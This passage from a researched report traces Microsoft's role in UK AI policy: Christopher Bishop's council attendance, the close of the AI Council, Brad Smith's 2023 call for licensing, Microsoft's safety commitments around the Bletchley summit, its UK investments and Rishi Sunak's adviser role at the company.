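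Bishop's biographies say he was appointed to the Council for Science and Technology in 2019, but the council's meeting summaries for September and December that year don't list him among those who attended or sent apologies. He first appears at the meeting of 4 and 5 March 2020. Government Science and Engineering's *Providing science advice to government* (2020) includes a photograph of new members appointed that month. Perhaps the government chose him in late 2019 and his term began in March.

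He attended at least part of nine of the twelve CST meetings for which he was listed. The table compares the two councils. Dashes mark gaps in the AI Council's minutes.

| Meeting | AI Council | CST |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Apologies | Not listed |
| December 2019 | Apologies | Not listed |
| March 2020 | Apologies | Attended |
| June 2020 | Attended | Attended |
| September 2020 | Attended | Attended |
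| December 2020 | Apologies | Attended |
| March 2021 | Apologies | Attended |
| May and July 2021 | Attended (May) | Attended (July) |
| September 2021 | Apologies | Attended |
| December 2021 | – | Attended first day |
| March and April 2022 | Apologies (April) | Apologies (March) |
| June 2022 | – | Attended first day |
| September 2022 | Apologies | Apologies |
| December 2022 | – | Apologies |
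| March and April 2023 | Not listed (April) | Not listed (March) |
| June 2023 | Not listed | Not listed |

Two of Bishop's absences from the AI Council were probably due to clashes with CST meetings. The CST met on 2 and 3 December 2020 and on 10 and 11 March 2021, and the AI Council met on the second day each time. Bishop attended the CST meetings, as did Smith, who was also a member of both bodies. The dates also overlapped in June 2020, but Bishop attended both meetings.

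Bishop may have lost little access to ministers by missing the AI Council meeting in March 2021, because Dowden, who spoke to the council that day, was also a guest at the CST's meeting. Over his whole term, Bishop attended three CST meetings at which Boris Johnson was present, in March 2020, July 2021 and June 2022. Few company scientists meet a prime minister that often, but he was one of about twenty members each time, and the July 2021 meeting was held largely by video.

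These discussions were seldom about AI. In June 2022, members advised Johnson on how growing companies could raise money and how the government could encourage innovation through its purchasing. The CST's other projects at the time covered health, net zero, engineering biology and international partnerships. None of the projects named in its April 2021 work programme, or in its summaries from September 2021 to December 2022, was specifically about AI. The CST had advised the government on robotics, automation and AI before Bishop joined (Council for Science and Technology, *Meeting summary*, 2017).

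On 1 December 2021, with Bishop present, the Council for Science and Technology (CST) discussed computer science in British schools, the topic closest to the lab's earlier public work. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, described the state of the subject in schools, and members then agreed that it should count as foundational alongside mathematics, according to the council's *CST meeting summary, 1 and 2 December 2021*. Peyton Jones and his fellow campaigners had argued for something similar, but England had already made this reform by the time the CST supported it.

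In September 2022 the Council for Science and Technology (CST) discussed autonomous systems and how regulation might need to change for them. Paul Newman, a roboticist at Oxford, led the discussion. Bishop sent his apologies, according to the *CST meeting summary, 28 and 29 September 2022*.

### When did he leave?

Bishop last appears in the records of the Council for Science and Technology (CST) in December 2022, when he again sent apologies (*CST meeting summary, 7 and 8 December 2022*). The *CST meeting summary, 22 and 23 March 2023* does not list him. A three-year term beginning in March 2020 would have ended at about that time. Two other members, Philip Bond and Dervilla Mitchell, dropped off the lists at the same time, so this looks like ordinary turnover.

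His departure from the AI Council is harder to date. He sent apologies on 27 September 2022, but the council's April 2023 minutes don't list him as either present or absent. He may have attended so little in 2022 because he moved that year from running the lab to AI for Science.

Bishop had almost certainly left the Council for Science and Technology (CST) before its most notable discussion of AI in this period. On 14 June 2023, Rishi Sunak, by then Prime Minister, told members about the AI safety summit planned for that autumn. Members also met the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, and advised him on subjects including the economic opportunities from AI. The CST's *CST meeting summary 14 and 15 June 2023* does not list Bishop. Its *Meeting summary, September 2023* does not list him either, and he had no part in the members' advice that month on the energy needs of very large data centres, which Microsoft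 builds.

### The Royal Society and Parliament

Advice can also reach the government through the national academies. The Royal Society published a report on machine learning in 2017, and Bishop helped with public engagement for the project behind it. That work is evidence that the Society valued his ability to explain the subject, which he had shown in the Christmas Lectures, but not that he helped write the report's recommendations.

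In June 2020, the AI Council discussed how to respond to a House of Commons committee that was asking what a proposed research funding body, modelled on the American agency ARPA, should do. Members considered answering together but agreed to prepare individual responses. Bishop was at the meeting, but the minutes do not record who responded. The proposal was about science funding in general, so even a response from Bishop would not have been evidence from the lab on AI policy. The proposed body later became ARIA, the agency that Antony Rowstron joined from Microsoft.

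### The end of the AI Council

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. According to the minutes, members discussed where Britain should concentrate its research on AI safety and suggested trying to influence AI technologies before companies released them. An official explained that the government wanted a more flexible arrangement, consulting experts on particular subjects as needed. It planned to invite the Council's members to become such advisers.

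The UK government's *AI Council* (July 2023) gave the end of members' terms as the reason for the change and credited the Council with "a key role" in both the National AI Strategy and the government's plans for regulating AI. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, had called for the government to dissolve the Council. It is hard to know whether this made a difference, because ministers had already promised in March to review the Council's role.

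Much of the government's attention had moved to the Foundation Model Taskforce, a specialist team for AI safety and research that later became the AI Security Institute. The taskforce started with £100 million, while the AI Council had been made up of volunteers who gave about two days a quarter. Such a committee could comment on a strategy but was poorly suited to technical research on new AI models.

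Nobody from Microsoft appears to have been on the Council for Science and Technology (CST) by June 2025. The CST's *Meeting summary, June 2025* gives names without employers, but they don't include Bishop or any other scientist known from the lab. Priya Lakhani, a former AI Council member who founded the education technology company Century Tech, had joined by then. Government Technology's *New members appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* lists her among eight appointees.

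Microsoft attends a newer body, the AI Energy Council, which discusses how to supply AI with electricity. The UK government's *AI Energy Council* lists organisations rather than people, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and several energy companies. Microsoft takes part as a buyer of electricity, and the personal-capacity rules that applied to Bishop do not apply to it.

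## What did Microsoft say and commit to around the Bletchley summit, and what came of it?

In June 2023, five months before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked governments in a London visit to license the most powerful AI models, including those Microsoft sold. This was more regulation than ministers were offering, as they planned to rely on existing regulators. Smith spoke for the corporation, and the Cambridge lab hardly appears in these events.

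### Smith's case for licences

Smith told a conference of techUK, the technology trade association, that a powerful model should have to pass a safety review before a company could deploy it, as an aeroplane or a car does. Once it passed, "it probably should get a licence", he said, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*. He added that no country should completely trust "a set of companies" with the technology, according to *'Eyes wide open'*, Microsoft's account of the speech.

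Microsoft also wanted Britain to approve its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard at the time. The competition regulator had blocked the deal, a decision Smith had called "bad for Britain". He now said he was "in search of solutions", and the regulator cleared a revised deal that October. The dispute may explain his friendly tone, but not the licensing proposal, which Microsoft had already published in May for governments everywhere.

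Later in June, Brad Smith spoke at an event that Chatham House, the foreign affairs think tank, held with Microsoft and the Tony Blair Institute. The technology secretary, Chloe Smith, sent a video thanking "Brad Smith and the Microsoft Team" for the discussions. Brad Smith wanted both an international agency and national licensing, with licences for companies rather than individual engineers. He said, "Let's get the companies under control," which City AM adapted for its headline, *'Get the companies under control!'*

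Smith's model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency whose common safety standards let an aircraft fly from one country to another. He argued that if ten countries each required a different safety process, development would slow and people would make more mistakes. Tony Blair, on the same panel, doubted that the summit would produce the "new paradigm" for safety that Smith hoped for. According to Chatham House's transcript, *Global AI Governance*, Blair would have been content if it showed politicians how large the problem was.

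Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a version of its proposals for the UK published after the summit, describes the licences in more detail. A business using AI in an ordinary application would mostly just have to obey existing law. The developer of a highly capable model would have to meet safety and security requirements before release, and would then need a licence to deploy the model for permitted uses. The model could run only in a licensed data centre. To get its licence, the data centre's operator would have to show that it had good security and complied with export controls, among other things.

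The obvious objection to licences is that they protect large companies. Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow digital secretary, also favoured licensing, but she told the techUK conference that she understood the worry about "blocking out smaller players" and creating monopolies. A large company can spread the cost of tests and lawyers over many sales, while a start-up has to pay before it has sold anything. Microsoft has an additional interest because it owns many data centres, and a rule that powerful models must run in licensed ones would send business to companies like it.

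Microsoft comes closest to answering this objection when it says the rules would cover only "a defined class of highly capable foundation models", with duties that depended on the risk. This would exempt a start-up that makes software for dentists, but one trying to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT and Microsoft's partner, would need a licence just as it became a serious rival. However, a model's danger does not depend on who builds it, so the objection is mainly a reason to keep the largest companies from designing the tests.

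### The October answer

Before the summit, the government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies. Microsoft (2023) answered on 26 October. Its reply covered the nine areas that the government had asked about:

- responsible capability scaling, which means adding safeguards as models become more powerful
- testing models, including by "red teams" who attack them to find weaknesses
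- reporting on models and sharing information
- security, including protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work
- handling reports of flaws found after release
- labelling AI-generated material
- research into AI's risks
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls on the data that go into models

Microsoft was most specific about security, where it had decades of practice. It had run an AI red team since 2018. It encrypted model weights, gave staff only time-limited access to its data centres and logged their entry requests. That month it had also begun paying outsiders up to $15,000 for finding flaws in its AI products, starting with Bing, although it paid up to $250,000 for flaws in some other products.

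The first area, capability scaling, mattered most for a summit about frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. Microsoft got its frontier models from OpenAI, so the procedure involved both companies. Microsoft described it roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI develops a new model on Microsoft's supercomputers.
2. The two companies have agreed on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra care. If a model reaches one, they must review it before its first release or before it goes into further products.
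3. Staff prepare detailed documents on the model's risks, how they measured them and what they did about them. The evidence can include attacks by testers and evaluations by outsiders.
4. A joint Deployment Safety Board reviews the model, including what it is able to do. The companies set up this process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4.
5. Microsoft then carries out its own review of the model inside the finished product, where it can add more safeguards and test whether they work.

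The fifth step is useful because the same model can be safer in one product than in another. Microsoft, for example, released the Bing chatbot gradually, filtered its output and limited the number of exchanges in a conversation.

But Microsoft did not say what the thresholds were, so a reader could not tell whether a model would reach one by helping someone make a weapon, by writing computer viruses or just by being better than the last model. Microsoft also did not say who sat on the board, what would happen if it and OpenAI disagreed, or what result would stop a release. Outside evaluations were to happen "as appropriate", which left the choice to the companies. Microsoft referred the government to OpenAI's answer for details of OpenAI's own risk policy, which was still unfinished.

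The government learned that a procedure existed but could not check whether it was strict. Some secrecy about dangerous capabilities is reasonable, but knowing who sat on the board would not have helped a criminal.

Microsoft became more specific after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. It published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025. The framework lists three kinds of capability to watch: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy. Microsoft rates a model's risk in each from low to critical, and a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards before deployment. This answers much of the question about thresholds, although Microsoft still does the rating.

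### What did the companies agree to at Bletchley?

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, 2 November, a smaller group of governments met the companies to discuss testing. Microsoft attended, as did Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the companies but not their representatives.

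In the statement, participants acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test their models and reduce the risks. Governments recognised their growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place before and after release. They planned to pay for public testing and to share results with one another where they safely could. Britain's contribution was the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the summit to test advanced models and later renamed the AI Security Institute.

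None of this legally bound Microsoft. The statement has no deadline for handing over a model and no penalty for refusing, and it gives governments no power to stop a release. It also does not mention licences, which Smith had called for throughout June.

Six days later, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, described a firmer deal to MPs than the published text contains. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before releasing them, and called this "a landmark agreement". Clifford had helped to prepare the summit and may have known of unpublished assurances, but he was also presenting his own work in his last week in the job. The published text is the better guide to what anyone could hold Microsoft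 to.

Clifford also gave good reasons for not leaving the job to companies. They do not know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them, and they are under pressure to hurry. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, he said, and waiting that long again would be much harder. The same pressure applies to the Deployment Safety Board, since both companies on it make money when a model is released.

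Others objected to the guest list. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, signed an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity, saying it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected by AI while the companies that built the systems helped to shape the rules. The complaint fits Microsoft well, as it co-hosted a discussion about the summit in June and attended the summit itself in November. But the summit dealt with testing unreleased models, so the companies that had those models needed to be there.

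### Where was the lab?

Neither Microsoft's October answer nor the testing statement mentions the Cambridge lab, though the answer describes Microsoft's research division as a whole and mentions Christopher Bishop's AI for Science team. People from the lab could still have helped with drafts or given advice privately.

Microsoft used the lab in its later approaches to government. *Harnessing the Power of AI for the Public Sector*, Microsoft's proposals for whichever party won the 2024 election, cited the company's "world-leading pure research facility in Cambridge" as part of its record of investing in Britain. Microsoft mentioned the lab again when it announced a much larger investment in 2025. Both times, it used the lab as evidence that it was good for the country, and the policy proposals had little to do with the lab's research.

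### The AI Security Institute and its new home

Four weeks after the summit, Microsoft promised to work with the new institute on responsible AI practices. It made a more definite commitment in February 2026, when it and OpenAI joined the institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at over £27 million, for some 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, but the announcement did not include a figure for Microsoft.

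The other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and ARIA. The seven advisers named in the announcement include a scientist from Google DeepMind but nobody from Microsoft. Such backing gives a company some goodwill and contact with the institute, but little obvious control over who gets the grants. By then Microsoft was also working with the government on ways to evaluate deepfake detection tools, according to GovCon Exec.

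In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run AI policy since 2023. Computer Weekly reported that the AI Security Institute was moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Burnham also set up an AI taskforce, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, says the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet are responsible for AI.

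Microsoft had asked for something similar in 2024, when it proposed a unit "at the heart of Whitehall" to speed up the use of AI in public services. It would be rash to credit Microsoft with the move, because its proposal built on an idea from the Tony Blair Institute and came two years and two changes of prime minister earlier.

The licences Smith proposed remain the least successful part of the campaign. Nearly three years after Bletchley, Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that calls for regulation were still growing louder.

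### £2.5 billion, then £22 billion

The first large investment, £2.5 billion from Microsoft, came soon after the Bletchley summit, and people have confused the two. ITPro's *Microsoft to invest billions in UK AI infrastructure as foreign interest surges* (2023) reports that the government announced the investment at a different event, the Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace in late November 2023. Microsoft gave the details on 30 November, four weeks after Bletchley.

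In *Our investment in AI infrastructure, skills and security* (2023), Microsoft promised to spend the money on data centres over three years, bring more than 20,000 advanced AI chips to the UK by 2026, train a million people in AI skills and give British researchers priority access to some of its chips. Sunak connected the announcement with the summit, saying that Britain had "started the global conversation on AI" earlier that month, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft to Invest $3.2 Billion in the UK AI Industry* (2023). The connection suited both sides, but Microsoft was also building because customers wanted more computing power than it could supply.

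In September 2025, on the eve of President Trump's state visit, Microsoft (2025) announced $30 billion, or about £22 billion, for the four years from 2025 to 2028. Half is capital spending, and the other half is for running the company's existing British operations, including its 6,000 staff. The total is almost nine times the first investment, but capital spending is the fairer comparison with 2023. It comes to roughly £2.75 billion a year, more than triple the earlier plan's little over £0.8 billion a year. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals might count some of the money twice.

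The new plan includes a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips, built with the British company Nscale. Microsoft said that an investment of this size, £22 billion, depended "in no small measure" on the government's work to reform planning, increase the electricity supply and create "a more stable and open regulatory environment". Two years earlier, in 2023, it had asked Britain to require licences for a few AI models. That request is consistent with wanting easier rules for building data centres, but Microsoft linked the investment only to the easier rules.

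The government also buys from Microsoft. In October 2024 its purchasing agency signed an agreement with the company that covers about £9 billion of public spending over five years. Britain's competition regulator investigated the cloud computing market, which Microsoft and Amazon dominate, and its inquiry recommended considering special rules for both companies. Ministers were dealing with Microsoft as an investor and a supplier while the regulator was examining its market power.

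### Sunak's job at Microsoft

In October 2025, Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft. He had left office in July 2024 and was still an MP. Former ministers had to seek advice on such jobs from a watchdog, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) records that he told the committee he would advise Microsoft's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends and speak at company events, but would not advise on UK policy. He also said he would give his salary to the Richmond Project, a charity he had launched that February.

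The committee did not think anyone could reasonably suspect Sunak of having made decisions as prime minister with this job in mind. The Cabinet Office said his part in the Bletchley summit had led to no decisions specific to Microsoft. The committee was more worried about his knowledge and contacts, especially while technology companies were lobbying over how to regulate AI. It set five conditions.

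| Condition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| No use of privileged information from his time in office | No end date |
| No lobbying the UK government for Microsoft, and no use of his government contacts to help it | Two years from leaving office |
| No advice on Microsoft's bids for UK government work or its contracts | Two years from leaving office |
| Only strategic, economic and geopolitical advice that does not conflict with his time as prime minister | Two years from leaving office |
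| No starting contact with the UK government on Microsoft's behalf | Two years from leaving office |

The two years ran from July 2024, so four of the five conditions expired in July 2026, about nine months after Sunak took the job. Burnham also reorganised AI policy in July 2026. As an MP, Sunak was under a separate parliamentary ban on paid lobbying, which did not depend on the committee's dates.

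As well as Sunak's role at Microsoft, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered a paid adviser role for him at Anthropic, which had also attended the Bletchley summit. The committee updated its letters on both roles on the same day.
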